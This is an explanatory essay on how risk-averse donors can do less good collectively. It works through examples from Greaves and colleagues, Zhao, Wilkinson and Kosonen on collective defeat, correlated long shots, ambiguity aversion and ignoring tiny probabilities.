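In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all take the same simple action, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes a second action while the other nine take a third. Any other combination earns nothing. If the robots must all follow the same rule, they do best to take the simple action, because trying for the slightly larger reward would too often leave them with nothing. So people who care only about the common good can reasonably accept a little less than the best possible result.

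*Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games* says that standard game theory does not explain how people with common interests come to choose the best equilibrium. Theories of team reasoning propose that each person works out what the group should do and then does their part. This would be enough for donors who already share an aim, but Rio and Renzo would first have to adopt one.

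Rio and Renzo could remain risk-averse and still fund the long shots if they cared about how certain they are of the difference they make together. Two safe grants would then score √3, or about 1.73, while two long shots would score 2. Greaves and colleagues note that a group with this shared concern cannot suffer strong collective defeat among its own members. But they ask why the group should include only Rio and Renzo rather than everyone. They think including everyone would probably lead back to ordinary concern for how well the world goes, though they don't work this out in detail.

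### In what sense the result is worse

Rio and Renzo both think it better to save four lives than three, so two safe grants are certainly worse than two long shots by their shared measure of good. But each also wants to be sure of making a difference, and the safe grants are better by that standard. Before the coin lands, each donor gives two safe grants a score of 1.22 and two long shots a score of 1.

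If both donors had funded long shots, they would disagree about that choice after the coin landed. One would have saved four lives and be glad, while the other would have saved nobody and wish they had both chosen the safe option. Greaves and colleagues conclude that this is not a case of collective self-defeat, in which every donor ends up with a result that is worse by their own preferences.

The case is not a prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason. Two prisoners who both confess would each prefer that both had stayed silent, so they would sign an enforceable agreement to stay silent. Rio and Renzo would both refuse an enforceable agreement to fund the long shots. Greaves and colleagues say that difference-making risk aversion can also produce collective self-defeat in other cases, but these matter less to them because people with different personal aims are already known to get into prisoner's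 dilemmas.

The people who lose in this case are the ones the grants could have helped. A donor who only wants to be sure of making a difference themselves has no reason to regret the result. But it is a problem for a donor who funds the safe grant and believes they are choosing it to do good.

### Ordinary failures of coordination

People who care only about the common good sometimes do badly together too. Greaves and colleagues describe three ordinary ways this can happen, and their definition of collective defeat excludes all three.

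False beliefs are one reason two people can fail to get what they both want. Suppose Douglas and Gustav want to have lunch together and don't mind whether they eat curry or pizza, but they can't communicate. Douglas goes for curry and Gustav goes for pizza, each wrongly expecting to find the other there. This isn't an equilibrium, because either would have changed his plan if he had known the other's.

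Malin and Jill both preferred curry but met for pizza. Their beliefs were accurate, but they were in a bad equilibrium. Perhaps their department always goes to the pizza place after its seminar, so each expected the other to be there. A phone call would have been enough to fix this, without a binding promise.

Thomas and Lél disagree about the facts. Both prefer curry to pizza, but they have complicated relationships with the owners of the two restaurants. Thomas thinks that great happiness would follow if he went for pizza alone, and great suffering if Lél did. Lél thinks the reverse. Each therefore expects a better result from going for pizza, whatever the other does. So both go for pizza, although both think it would be better if they both went for curry. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who want the same thing. Funders who agree about what is good but disagree about which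 projects will work could face a similar dilemma.

Greaves and colleagues consider the objection that they designed their definition to leave out every failure that benevolent people are prone to. They answer that each excluded failure has a cause other than the preferences, such as a false belief, the lack of a phone or a disagreement about the facts. Rio and Renzo will fund the safe grants even if they know each other's plans, talk as long as they like and agree on every probability, so it is reasonable to blame their preference.

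The argument needs the premise that purely benevolent people never suffer strong collective defeat, and this still doesn't prove it. In the talk, Greaves and colleagues call the premise "thorny" and say it is not completely straightforward to defend. The proof above supports it only for donors who all use the same measure, including the same degree of risk aversion.

### Hong and Liu

Greaves and colleagues also give a case in which strong collective defeat occurs without any concern for one's own difference. Hong and Liu agree about what is good and care only about how good the world is, but Hong is risk averse about it and Liu is risk neutral. Each can do A or B, and a fair coin settles the rest. The example works for a range of numbers, of which these are one set:

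| Lives saved | Liu does A | Liu does B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong does A | 50 on heads, 150 on tails | 1 on heads, 201 on tails |
| Hong does B | 98 either way | 49 on heads, 149 on tails |

Liu looks only at the averages. If Hong does A, Liu can get an average of 100 by doing A or 101 by doing B. If Hong does B, Liu can get an average of 98 by doing A or 99 by doing B. Liu does B in both cases.

Suppose Hong judges outcomes by the square root of the number of lives saved. If Liu does A, Hong scores 9.66 by doing A and 9.90 by doing B, which removes the uncertainty. If Liu does B, Hong scores 7.59 by doing A and 9.60 by doing B. So Hong also does B in both cases. Together they save 49 or 149 people, one fewer in either outcome than the 50 or 150 they would have saved if both had done A.

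Greaves and colleagues see two possible responses. The first is to say that at least one donor is not truly benevolent, perhaps because benevolence requires a particular degree of risk aversion, such as none. The second is to exclude donors who differ in how risk averse they are about the world, much as the definition already excludes those who differ about the probabilities.

The second response seems better, because the first requires taking a side in the dispute between Buchak and Snowden over whether a benevolent person may be risk averse about the good. The second also fits what happens when Hong and Liu have the same attitude to risk. If both used the square root, Hong would do B and Liu would do A, saving 98 people for certain. If both were risk neutral, Hong would do A and Liu would do B, saving 1 or 201. No other combination dominates either result. Rio and Renzo already have identical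 preferences, so they have no difference to remove.

Hong and Liu could also solve their problem with a contract, because each prefers both doing A to both doing B. Hong scores the two results 9.66 and 9.60, and Liu's averages for them are 100 and 99. They are in a prisoner's dilemma and would both sign an enforceable agreement to do A, unlike Rio and Renzo, who would refuse the equivalent agreement.

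### Donors who dislike unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion about one's own difference can lead to the same kind of loss.

Greaves and colleagues imagine Catalina, who wants to improve her country's welfare. An election is coming, and nobody can put a reliable probability on the result. Afterward, she will be able to do good in proportion to the strength of her relationship with the winning party, but she has to build that relationship before the election. If she dislikes ambiguity about how much difference she makes, she will court both parties equally, so that she does the same amount of good whoever wins. If she dislikes ambiguity about how well the country does, she will tend to concentrate on the party whose victory would otherwise be worse for the country, since that narrows the gap between the two possible outcomes.

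Greaves and colleagues add two qualifications to their point that ambiguity aversion favours health charities over work on extinction risk. First, the estimates for asteroid defence are relatively well grounded, unlike those for threats such as nuclear war, engineered diseases or advanced AI. Second, global health programmes have very ambiguous effects on the further future, perhaps more ambiguous than those of extinction-risk work, so a donor who counts those effects may not find global health less ambiguous.

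The two-donor case uses the two urns from the earlier example: the known urn, which is half red and half black, and the unknown urn. Someone will draw one ball from each. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives. A win on the unknown urn does slightly more good, equal to saving 10 + *x* lives.

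Many people avoid the unknown urn whichever colour they are betting on, which someone who maximised expected value would never do. A maximiser who avoided it when betting on black would have to think black less than 50 per cent likely, and therefore red more than 50 per cent likely. One way to model people who avoid it for both colours is to assume that they have a range of probabilities and calculate a bet's expected value at the most and least favourable ends. They then take a weighted average of the two values, with a weight *α* on the less favourable one. If *α* is 1, they consider only the worst case, and if it is above one half, they are averse to ambiguity in this example.

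Suppose *x* is 0.5 and both women think the chance of black in the unknown urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. The chance of red then has the same range. A bet on the unknown urn has an expected value between 4.2 and 6.3, so they value it at 6.3 − 2.1*α*. A bet on the known urn is worth 5. They both choose the known urn if *α* is above about 0.62.

If both donors bet on the known urn, the ball will be either black or red, so exactly one of them will win and together they will save 10 lives. If both bet on the unknown urn, exactly one of them would also win, but together they would do 10.5 lives' worth of good. Each prefers the known urn whatever the other does, so the case meets the test for strong collective defeat.

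The loss in this example is small, but it grows if the donors are more averse or less sure of the odds. With the same range of probabilities and an *α* of 1, they would choose the known urn for any *x* below 2.5. If they thought the unknown urn might contain balls of only one colour, the range would run from 0 to 100 per cent, and an *α* of 0.75 would be enough for them to pass up almost 20 lives for the sake of 10.

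Donors who disliked ambiguity in the total number of lives saved could avoid the loss. Suppose they consider only the worst case and Rochana has already bet on the unknown urn. If Bussaba bets on it too, the total is certain to be 10.5. If she bets on the known urn, the expected total could be as low as 9.2, so she chooses the unknown urn. Two bets on the unknown urn are therefore an equilibrium, and no other pair of bets dominates it. Two bets on the known urn are also an equilibrium for these donors, so they might need to talk first.

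There is no equivalent of "Swap and sweeten" for ambiguity aversion, at least on this model. At each probability in the range, the expected difference made is the expected goodness of the world minus a number that is the same for every option. So if one option stochastically dominates another at every probability in the range, it also has the higher expected difference at every one, and the ambiguity-averse donor prefers it. The objection to ambiguity aversion depends on what happens when several donors have it. Someone who doesn't accept that one donor's preference can be faulted for what a group does will find less wrong with ambiguity aversion than with risk aversion. In the talk, Greaves and colleagues accept that ambiguity aversion may be more defensible.

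## From two donors to many: how numbers and correlation decide the loss

Two safe grants were certain to do less good than two long shots only because Rio's long shot succeeded exactly when Renzo's failed. Few real grants are linked in this way. Suppose instead that each long shot depends on its own coin toss. Two long shots then have a 25 per cent chance of saving eight lives, a 50 per cent chance of saving four and a 25 per cent chance of saving nobody. They still save four lives on average, against three for two safe grants, but one time in four they do worse, so the decision no longer meets the test for strong collective defeat.

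Rio and Renzo still fund the safe grants, because each long shot still makes a difference of either 0 or 4. But their choice is less clearly a bad mistake. If they applied the square root to the total number of lives saved, they would do best to fund one grant of each kind, which scores 1.79, compared with 1.73 for two safe grants and 1.71 for two long shots.

With more donors, the long shots become more and more likely to do better, provided that they don't all depend on the same thing.

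### From a hundred donors to ten thousand

Suppose each donor chooses between a safe grant that does 1 unit of good and a long shot with a 1 per cent chance of doing 150 units, or 1.5 units on average. The long shots succeed or fail independently, and the good they do adds up. A donor who applies the square root to their own difference scores the safe grant at 1 and the long shot at 0.12, however many other donors there are and whatever they fund. Everyone therefore funds the safe grant, and the group does two thirds of the good it would have done on average by funding the long shots.

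The table compares everyone funding safe grants with everyone funding long shots. The last two columns apply the square root to the group's total.

| Donors | Total, all safe | Average total, all long shots | Chance that long shots do worse | Score, all safe | Score, all long shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 37% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 13% | 32 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | under 0.1% | 100 | 122 |

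With 100 donors, one success is enough to beat the safe grants, but there is a 37 per cent chance that every long shot fails. With 1,000 donors, it takes seven successes to beat the safe grants, and the expected number is ten. With 10,000, it takes 67, and the expected number is 100.

The chance of doing worse falls because the long shots' average advantage grows faster than the spread of their results. The advantage is half a unit per donor, so it grows in proportion to the number of donors. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 100 donors to 10,000 raises the advantage from 50 to 5,000, but raises the standard deviation only from 149 to 1,492.

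A group that judged outcomes by the square root of its total would prefer all long shots to all safe grants once it had about 125 members. A smaller group could still do better with a mix of the two than with safe grants alone. With 100 donors, the best plan is for about two thirds to fund long shots, which scores 10.4. So even in a group small enough for caution to make sense, donors who each want to be sure of making a difference are more cautious than the group's own risk aversion justifies.

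But the result is never certain. With 10,000 donors, the chance that every long shot fails is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, and even that chance prevents strong collective defeat. To object to 10,000 safe grants, one has to assume that a benevolent person would accept a very small risk of doing less good for a very large chance of doing more. Nearly everyone would accept this assumption, but the argument about Rio and Renzo didn't need it.

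The number of donors required also depends on the long shot's chance of success. If that chance were one in a million and the long shot still did 1.5 units of good on average, a group that used the square root of its total would need about 1.2 million members before it preferred all long shots. There aren't enough people for Evie's chance of one in a trillion trillion. If everyone alive made a gift like hers, and the gifts succeeded or failed independently, the chance of any of them preventing extinction would be less than one in 100 trillion.

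### What the long shots have in common

The 1 per cent chance of success tells a donor nothing about how one long shot's result is related to another's. Here are three possibilities, all with the same odds and the same prize for each donor:

- *Exactly one in each hundred works.* The donors fund a hundred rival approaches to a problem, one each, and exactly one of the approaches is right. With more than a hundred donors, there are several such problems.
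- *The long shots are independent*, as in the table above.
- *The long shots share a cause.* There is an even chance that no long shot can work, perhaps because they all rely on the same mistaken theory. Otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance of success, independently of the others.

This table gives the chance that funding only long shots does worse than funding only safe grants. The last column scores the total by its square root, which gives 10,000 safe grants a score of 100.

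| | 100 donors | 1,000 donors | 10,000 donors | Score with 10,000 donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in each hundred works | 0% | 0% | 0% | 122.5 |
| Independent | 37% | 13% | under 0.1% | 122.3 |
| Shared cause | 57% | 50% | 50% | 86.5 |

The average total is the same in all three rows, so playing safe loses the same amount of good on average in each. When exactly one in each hundred long shots works, playing safe is certain to do less good, which makes the decision a case of strong collective defeat. When the long shots share a cause, the chance that they do worse than the safe options never falls below 50 per cent, however many donors there are.

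The differences between these cases are hard to see in any two grants. The chance that two particular long shots both succeed is zero if they are rival approaches to the same problem, 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, and 2 in 10,000 if they share the cause. The correlations are about −0.01, 0 and 0.01. If *σ* is the standard deviation of one grant's result and *ρ* is the correlation between any two, the variance of the average result of *n* grants is

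*σ*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρσ*²

As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches *ρσ*². Here *σ* is about 14.9, so with a correlation of 0.01 the standard deviation of the average never falls below about 1.5, which is three times the long shots' average advantage of 0.5. The combined result of ten thousand grants can therefore depend on a correlation too small to notice between any two of them.

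Adding donors protects a group from loss only if they back approaches that can fail independently. Suppose very many donors split equally among ten approaches, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being hopeless. Together, the long shots then have about a 17 per cent chance of doing worse than safe grants. With a hundred such approaches, the chance is under 0.1 per cent. To judge how much protection its size provides, a group should count the separate ways its grants could fail.

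Even when one shared factor determines whether any of the long shots can work, a group that is risk averse about its total shouldn't fund only safe grants. Ten thousand donors who value outcomes by the square root of the total do best if half of them fund long shots and half fund safe grants. The total is then 5,000 if the long shots cannot work and about 20,000 if they can. The expected square root is about 106, so the donors value this plan as highly as a certain total of 11,250. Donors with difference-making risk aversion still all fund safe grants, for a total of 10,000.

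With thousands of donors, the test for strong collective defeat is whether there is a group of fewer than 150 long shots that is certain to include a success. If there is, the donors who could fund that group can switch to it while everyone else continues to play safe. Those who switch give up fewer than 150 units in total and are certain to gain at least 150. A hundred rival approaches form such a group only if one of them must be right.

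### The long-run principle

The arithmetic for independent grants also applies to one person who makes many decisions. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao uses it to argue that people who are moderately risk averse about doing good should usually choose as if they were not risk averse.

In one of Zhao's examples, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has an even chance of saving everyone or nobody. Another is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the certain 400. But suppose health agencies face 100 such outbreaks, with independent results. Using the risky response every time then saves fewer people than using the certain one only if the risky response succeeds 39 times or fewer, which has a probability of 1.8 per cent. Zhao gives the figure as 2.8 per cent, but that includes the case of exactly 40 successes, in which the two policies save the same number.

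Zhao's general principle concerns a series of choices, each between an option A and an option B. It holds that anyone who is not extraordinarily risk averse will prefer taking A every time to taking B every time, under four conditions:

1. The series is long enough.
2. The results of the different choices are independent.
3. The series is "well-behaved". For example, no single choice has stakes that swamp all the others, and A's advantage doesn't dwindle to nothing while its risk stays the same.
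4. A has the higher expected value in every choice.

The principle holds even when the choices differ, which makes it much more useful, since few people face the same decision a hundred times. Zhao derives it from a theorem that the economist Stephen Ross published in 1999.

The theorem excludes people who are "extraordinarily risk averse", meaning that losses get worse for them exponentially, or faster, as they grow. For example, someone might find each extra dollar lost four times as bad as the one before. This person would be indifferent between losing 50 cents for certain and taking a one in three chance of losing a dollar, which seems only cautious. (Zhao says one in two, but the formula gives one in three.) But the same person would rather lose $50 for certain than take a one in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

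Independence matters here for the same reason it does with many donors. Someone might refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but accept 100 such bets, since the chance of losing money overall is only about 1 in 2,300. But if a single coin toss settles all 100 bets, the bettor either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, and Zhao points out that nobody who refused the single bet would accept this one. The principle therefore doesn't cover doubts about which moral theory is true. If a donor is wrong to think that future people matter as much as present ones, that mistake affects every grant made on that basis.

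Luck tends to even out over many gifts, so a donor who gives often can prefer long shots even if they care only about their own difference. Suppose a donor will make 1,000 gifts of the kind in the first table and applies the square root to the total difference they make over their lifetime. They will prefer 1,000 long shots, which score 38, to 1,000 safe grants, which score 32. A foundation may make that many grants, but someone who gives once a year for 50 years would do best to fund a safe grant every time.

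A thousand donors who each give once face the same gambles as one donor who gives 1,000 times, but each of them judges one gift on its own, and nobody who does so will fund a long shot. In *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, Stefánsson (2020) finds a similar problem within a single life. Many people who turn down one favourable gamble would accept a bundle of them. But if a person can decide only for the present, each "time-slice" of that person still has reason to refuse the gamble it faces, and the person ends up without the bundle. Zhao responds that people should stick to the plan they prefer for their whole life, and that groups should follow the rule that everyone would want everyone to follow.

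### Where the long run doesn't help

Zhao accepts that the principle has exceptions, such as when a person has only a few decisions left. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson argues that these exceptions are too common and important for the long run to make risk aversion irrelevant.

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways of spending $50 to prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. Surgery cures one person for certain. Lobbying a rich government to pay for better sanitation has a 1 per cent chance of sparing 101 people, so it is 1 per cent better on average. A donor who repeats this choice and applies the square root to the total will prefer lobbying only after about 2,540 repetitions. In the earlier example, about 125 gifts were enough because the long shot was 50 per cent better on average. When the long shot is only slightly better, a moderately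 risk-averse donor may not make enough gifts in a lifetime to prefer it.

For a donor who uses the weighting formula with *r*(*P*) = *P*², the number of gifts needed before lobbying overtakes surgery is much larger, at about 320,000. This formula values an option at the average result of the worse of two independent attempts. Eleven lobbying gifts are worth about 1.1, against 11 for surgery, and ten thousand are worth about 9,530, against 10,000. Wilkinson's preprint has lobbying overtaking surgery after 11 gifts and values 10,000 lobbying gifts at about 10,100, but that is their ordinary expected value, without the risk weighting. The corrected figures strengthen Wilkinson's case, because this form of risk aversion favors surgery for far larger numbers of gifts than the preprint suggests.

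Wilkinson describes four kinds of exception, and all of them matter for groups of donors as well.

If two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse person may always prefer the safer one, however often they face the choice. For example, they may keep choosing a sure 1 over an even chance of 0 or 2. Having many donors strengthens the case for long shots only if long shots are better on average, so donors who think safe grants are just as good on average have no reason to switch.

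Very high stakes are another exception. Suppose a square-root donor will do 10,000 units of good in other ways. This donor narrowly prefers a 1 per cent chance of 150 more units to a sure 1, by 100.0075 to 100.0050. If both prizes are a million times larger, the donor prefers the sure one by 1,005 to 221. Wilkinson cites the philanthropist Katharine McCormick's decision whether to fund research on the contraceptive pill as one of unusual importance. A group of donors is in a similar position if one of them has most of the money and puts it all into one project, because the others' grants are then too small to even out the result.

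Some risk attitudes never change with repetition. Someone with an exponential curve makes the same choice about a gamble however much they have already won or lost, so if they refuse one gamble, they will refuse any number of independent copies. Wilkinson's theorem for curves seems to assume this is the only problem, but the theorem needs a stricter condition. The curve −*e*⁻ᵛ − *e*⁻²ᵛ, where *v* is the amount of good, satisfies the theorem's condition because it becomes less risk averse as *v* grows. But someone with this curve would still choose a sure 1 over an even chance of 0 or 3, however many times the choice is repeated. Zhao's condition correctly rules this curve out.

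The last exception is donors with few decisions left, such as Wilkinson's example of an elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune. If a donor considers each gift together with only what they expect to do afterwards, they will judge the final gift by itself, and a risk-averse donor may choose the safe grant. This assumes the donor ignores the good they have already done. A square-root donor who counts it will treat a small last gift much like an earlier one, although leaving most of a fortune would still have high stakes.

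Uncertainty about the rest of the world can also favour long shots. Wilkinson notes that if one option has a higher expected value than another and this uncertainty is large enough, the total outcome with the first option stochastically dominates the total outcome with the second. If that holds for a group of donors, everyone who cares only about how good the world is should want the group to fund the independent long shots, however risk averse they are. But the donors would have to estimate whether the uncertainty is large enough compared with what is at stake in the grants.

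### Donors who ignore tiny chances

Some donors refuse long shots because they treat sufficiently small chances as zero. This is different from risk aversion, since such a donor may be happy to take a gamble with a 1 in 100 chance of success. Greaves and colleagues say that ignoring small chances leads to very similar problems, and refer to the philosopher Petra Kosonen's work.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each of which costs a little to use and has only a tiny chance of hitting the asteroid, but if enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. Suppose there are a million systems, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and that their operators ignore any chance below 1 in 10,000. An operator has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making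 the difference if nobody else fires, and a smaller chance if others do, because they may stop the asteroid anyway. Each operator ignores these chances, so nobody fires, even though the chance of a collision would have been only about 1 in 22,000 if everyone had.

People often defend voting by saying that one vote, though very unlikely to decide an election, would do so much good if it did that voting is worthwhile on average. Kosonen points out that someone who ignores tiny chances cannot use this defence, for voting or for preventing the asteroid collision. To avoid the collision, the operators would have to consider the chance that they make a difference together. Under this principle, which Kosonen calls "Collective Difference-Making", a donor ignores a chance only if it is negligible for the whole group.

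Correlation matters here too. Suppose a stranger offers to use magic to give each person a vast number of happy days in return for a little money. The stranger either has magical powers or doesn't, so the chance that anybody gets the happy days is no higher if everyone pays than if one person does. Kosonen concludes that under Collective Difference-Making, people may ignore this offer, but not an equally small chance that is independent for each person.

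Kosonen applies the argument to a donor called Shivani, who has $10,000. By the estimates Kosonen uses, this money would save about 2.5 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation. It would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion if spent on AI safety, 1 in 50 trillion if spent on pandemic prevention, and 1 in 33,000 trillion if spent on asteroid detection. Shivani might therefore ignore all three risks. But Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the risk over the next hundred years is 0.1 per cent and that the money would remove one hundredth of it.

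Whether 1 in 100,000 is large enough depends on the threshold. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day. By that standard the group could ignore its chance too, but by Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 it could not. Kosonen regards the estimate as conservative and notes that the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, though over all future time. If $1 billion removed one hundredth of a 5 per cent risk, the chance would be 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds. The argument therefore needs either a less conservative estimate of the risk or a group with more to spend. It also assumes that a billion dollars' worth of AI safety grants would not all fail for the same reason.

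A utilitarian can object that the group's chance is irrelevant to what any member should do, because utilitarians compare how well things might go under the options they actually have. Shivani can give her own $10,000 to AI safety or to malaria nets, but she cannot give a billion dollars. To work out the group's chance, she has to consider options that only other people have, and it is unclear why those should affect which of her own options is better. Knowing that the result would be bad if everyone ignored tiny chances doesn't seem to help her either, since she doesn't decide what everyone does.

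Kosonen considers several reasons for counting the group's chance anyway. First, groups may have reasons to act that give their members reasons to do their part. Second, perhaps people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Third, a donor's choice may be evidence of what similar donors will do, in which case Shivani should choose as if for all of them. A utilitarian could accept the second or third reason, but the third would make little difference if others' choices are only weakly related to Shivani's.

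Kosonen also admits that the principle has problems. It isn't clear who belongs to the group, or how anyone could know how many others face similar choices. If Shivani leaves some people out, she and they may together produce the kind of bad result the principle was meant to prevent. If she includes everyone, her choice between two charities could depend on what is happening in a distant galaxy. And with enough people in the group, she might never be able to ignore a tiny chance.

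Kosonen's conclusion doesn't depend on solving these problems. If Collective Difference-Making is right, donors to AI safety cannot dismiss their small individual chances. If it is wrong, people who ignore tiny chances will let the asteroid hit, which Kosonen takes as a reason not to ignore tiny chances. So a donor who wants to keep ignoring them can't rely on the utilitarian objection alone, and would also have to explain why the collision doesn't count against doing so. A donor who maximises expected value doesn't need to consider the group's chance, and fires at the asteroid whenever a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the Earth is worth the small sacrifice.

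Ignoring tiny chances can also lead a single donor to choose the worse option. In another of Kosonen's examples, humanity will last one billion years unless a space programme succeeds. The first programme gives a 3 per cent chance of two billion years and a 2 per cent chance of five billion. The second gives a 4 per cent chance of two billion and a 1 per cent chance of five billion. The two programmes have the same result in every case except one, in which the first gives humanity five billion years and the second gives two billion, so the second is statewise dominated. Suppose a donor compares each programme with doing nothing, groups together the cases in which it makes the same difference, and ignores any group with a chance of 2 per cent or less. The donor then ignores both chances of five billion years, compares 3 per cent with 4 per cent, and picks the second programme.

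## Whether a donor has reason to give the preference up

Donors who do badly together may still each have chosen well, so examples like Rio and Renzo don't by themselves tell any one donor to choose differently. Greaves and colleagues try to connect the group's result to the donor's motive with what they call the Collective Defeat Argument:

1. Truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to strong collective defeat.
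2. Difference-making risk aversion can lead to it.
3. So difference-making risk aversion is not truly benevolent.

One example is enough to support the second premise. Rio and Renzo fund two safe grants that do 3 lives' worth of good, when two long shots would certainly have done 4. The first premise is harder to establish. Greaves and colleagues admit that the argument isn't "entirely watertight", since someone could hold that benevolent people may suffer collective defeat even when they could easily avoid it. They find this position unattractive. They think benevolence is a virtue because benevolent people tend to do good under normal conditions. They see no reason to apply that standard only to one person at a time, so they doubt that a trait is benevolence if people who share it do less good together.

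This reply doesn't fully support the premise that benevolent preferences never lead to strong collective defeat. It is only about normal conditions, and two long shots of which exactly one must succeed are far from normal. The reply applies better to the earlier example of thousands of donors with independent long shots, where each safe grant does 1 unit of good and each long shot does 1.5 on average. Those donors don't meet the strict test, because all the long shots could fail, but by choosing the safe grants they do a third less good on average than they would with the long shots.

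The premise is also false as it stands if the group can be infinite. Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action* describes a puzzle in which infinitely many people each have a slice of apple. If only finitely many of them eat their slices, everyone goes to heaven, but if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. The apple is pleasant to eat, and one more eater never turns a finite number into an infinite one. Each person therefore makes the outcome slightly better by eating, whatever the others do. So benevolent people will all eat and go to hell. This meets the definition of strong collective defeat, although nobody in the puzzle cares how much difference they personally make.

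The proof that donors with a shared measure can avoid such a defeat starts from the best combination of choices. The apple eaters have no best combination, because one more eater would improve on any finite number. The first premise must therefore be limited to decisions that have a best combination. This hardly weakens the argument, since a finite group choosing among finitely many grants always has a best combination.

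Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the preference isn't benevolent. Greaves and colleagues don't assume that promoting the good is all there is to morality, so they leave open whether the preference is wrong. They think the conclusion matters anyway, because benevolence is the most important moral consideration in many situations and because many people who have the preference believe they are being benevolent. But a donor who never meant to be purely benevolent can accept the whole argument and keep the preference.

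### Why a lone donor should care

Rio cannot make Renzo fund a long shot. In the talk, Greaves and colleagues acknowledge this as a reason to doubt the first premise, because a better outcome was certain only if both donors acted differently, and neither could ensure that both did.

But if Rio switches to the long shot while Renzo funds the safe grant, the average total rises from 3 to 3.5, although there is an even chance that the actual total falls to 1.5. So Rio can't object that switching alone would achieve nothing, only that the gain is uncertain.

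People who think they should do their part in large collective efforts often rely on uncertain gains of this kind. Hedden discusses an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan about buying chicken from factory farms. One purchase probably won't change how many chickens the farms raise. But suppose every 10,000th purchase leads to an order for another 10,000 chickens. Each purchase then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 10,000 chickens to suffer, which is one chicken on average. Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objects that the supply chain has slack, since a wholesaler can sell leftover meat for dog food, for example. Hedden replies that slack generally makes a purchase less likely to have any effect, but makes the effect larger when there is one.

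Someone who applied the square root to their own difference would give Kagan's argument little weight. They would value a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 10,000 chickens as highly as a certainty of sparing one chicken a ten-thousandth of its suffering. If everyone reasoned this way, they would all keep buying chicken. A donor who thinks people should do their part in such cases therefore has some reason to distrust the preference, even if they can't influence other donors.

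### Choosing the rule that everyone should follow

Zhao has a more direct answer to the lone donor. It starts from three principles that a risk-averse person could follow:

- Choose the option that looks best when considered alone.
- Choose the option that looks best in combination with what others are going to do.
- Choose the option required by the rule that one would most like everyone to follow.

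Under either of the first two principles, moderately risk-averse people may all choose safe options and together produce a result that every one of them strongly dislikes. The third, Zhao's long-run principle, avoids this. Under it, each person should consistently choose the options with the highest expected value, because nearly everyone would prefer that people do so.

Zhao considers the objection that this gives the group a reason to follow the rule but gives none to a member who cannot influence the others. Zhao replies that a member who breaks the rule needs a reason to excuse only themselves, and has none, because everyone else is in the same position and knows the same things. Claiming an exception anyway means failing to see others as equals. Zhao presents this reply as a sketch, and it will appeal most to people who think of morality as a set of rules that equals would accept.

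A donor who funds a long shot while everyone else plays safe still does more good on average than they would by playing safe too. This differs from situations where following a good rule can be disastrous if others don't, as when one side in a war lays down its arms and the other does not.

A bigger difficulty is that Zhao's argument is about people who are risk averse about how much good gets done. Rio is risk averse about Rio's own difference, and so ranks the rules differently. Rio scores two safe grants higher than two long shots, so Rio would most like both donors to follow the rule of funding safe grants. Having thousands of donors would not change this, because each would still score their own safe grant higher. Zhao's argument works only for donors who judge the rules by how much good the rules would do, even if they judge individual grants by their own difference. A donor who believes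 that playing safe is a way of doing good should be willing to judge the rules by that standard.

### Treating one's choice as evidence

Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that donors who accept *evidential decision theory* already have reason to choose as if for many people. This theory ranks options by how well things are likely to go given that one chooses them, so it counts what a choice reveals as well as what it causes.

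The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted the person would take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because someone who does so will almost certainly find the million. *Causal decision theory*, the main rival, recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes.

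Wilkinson applies this to a choice between rescuing one person for certain and taking a 1 in 37 chance of rescuing 38. The universe contains a vast number of people who face similar choices, and many of them think in similar ways. Whichever option someone chooses, they learn that many of these people will probably choose it too. Under evidential decision theory, the person choosing should therefore compare many gambles with many safe rescues. With enough independent gambles, most forms of risk aversion favour the gambles.

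A person who applies the square root to the total number of rescues will prefer the gamble once about 360 people, including themselves, make the same choice. A person who squares the chance of each improvement, as in the weighting formula, needs about 16,500. Wilkinson says that 1,000 repetitions are enough for both, but this is right only for the square root. However many people make the same choice, some risk-averse people will still prefer the safe option.

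Wilkinson closes this gap by appealing to leading theories in cosmology, which imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people facing near-identical choices. Both options then lead to infinitely many rescues, so comparing totals can't show which is better. Wilkinson instead counts the good done within a region of space and time and lets the region grow. One outcome is better than another if it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, wherever the region is centred. By this test, infinitely many gambles will, with probability 1, turn out better than infinitely many safe rescues, so the gamble is the right choice under every plausible theory of risk aversion.

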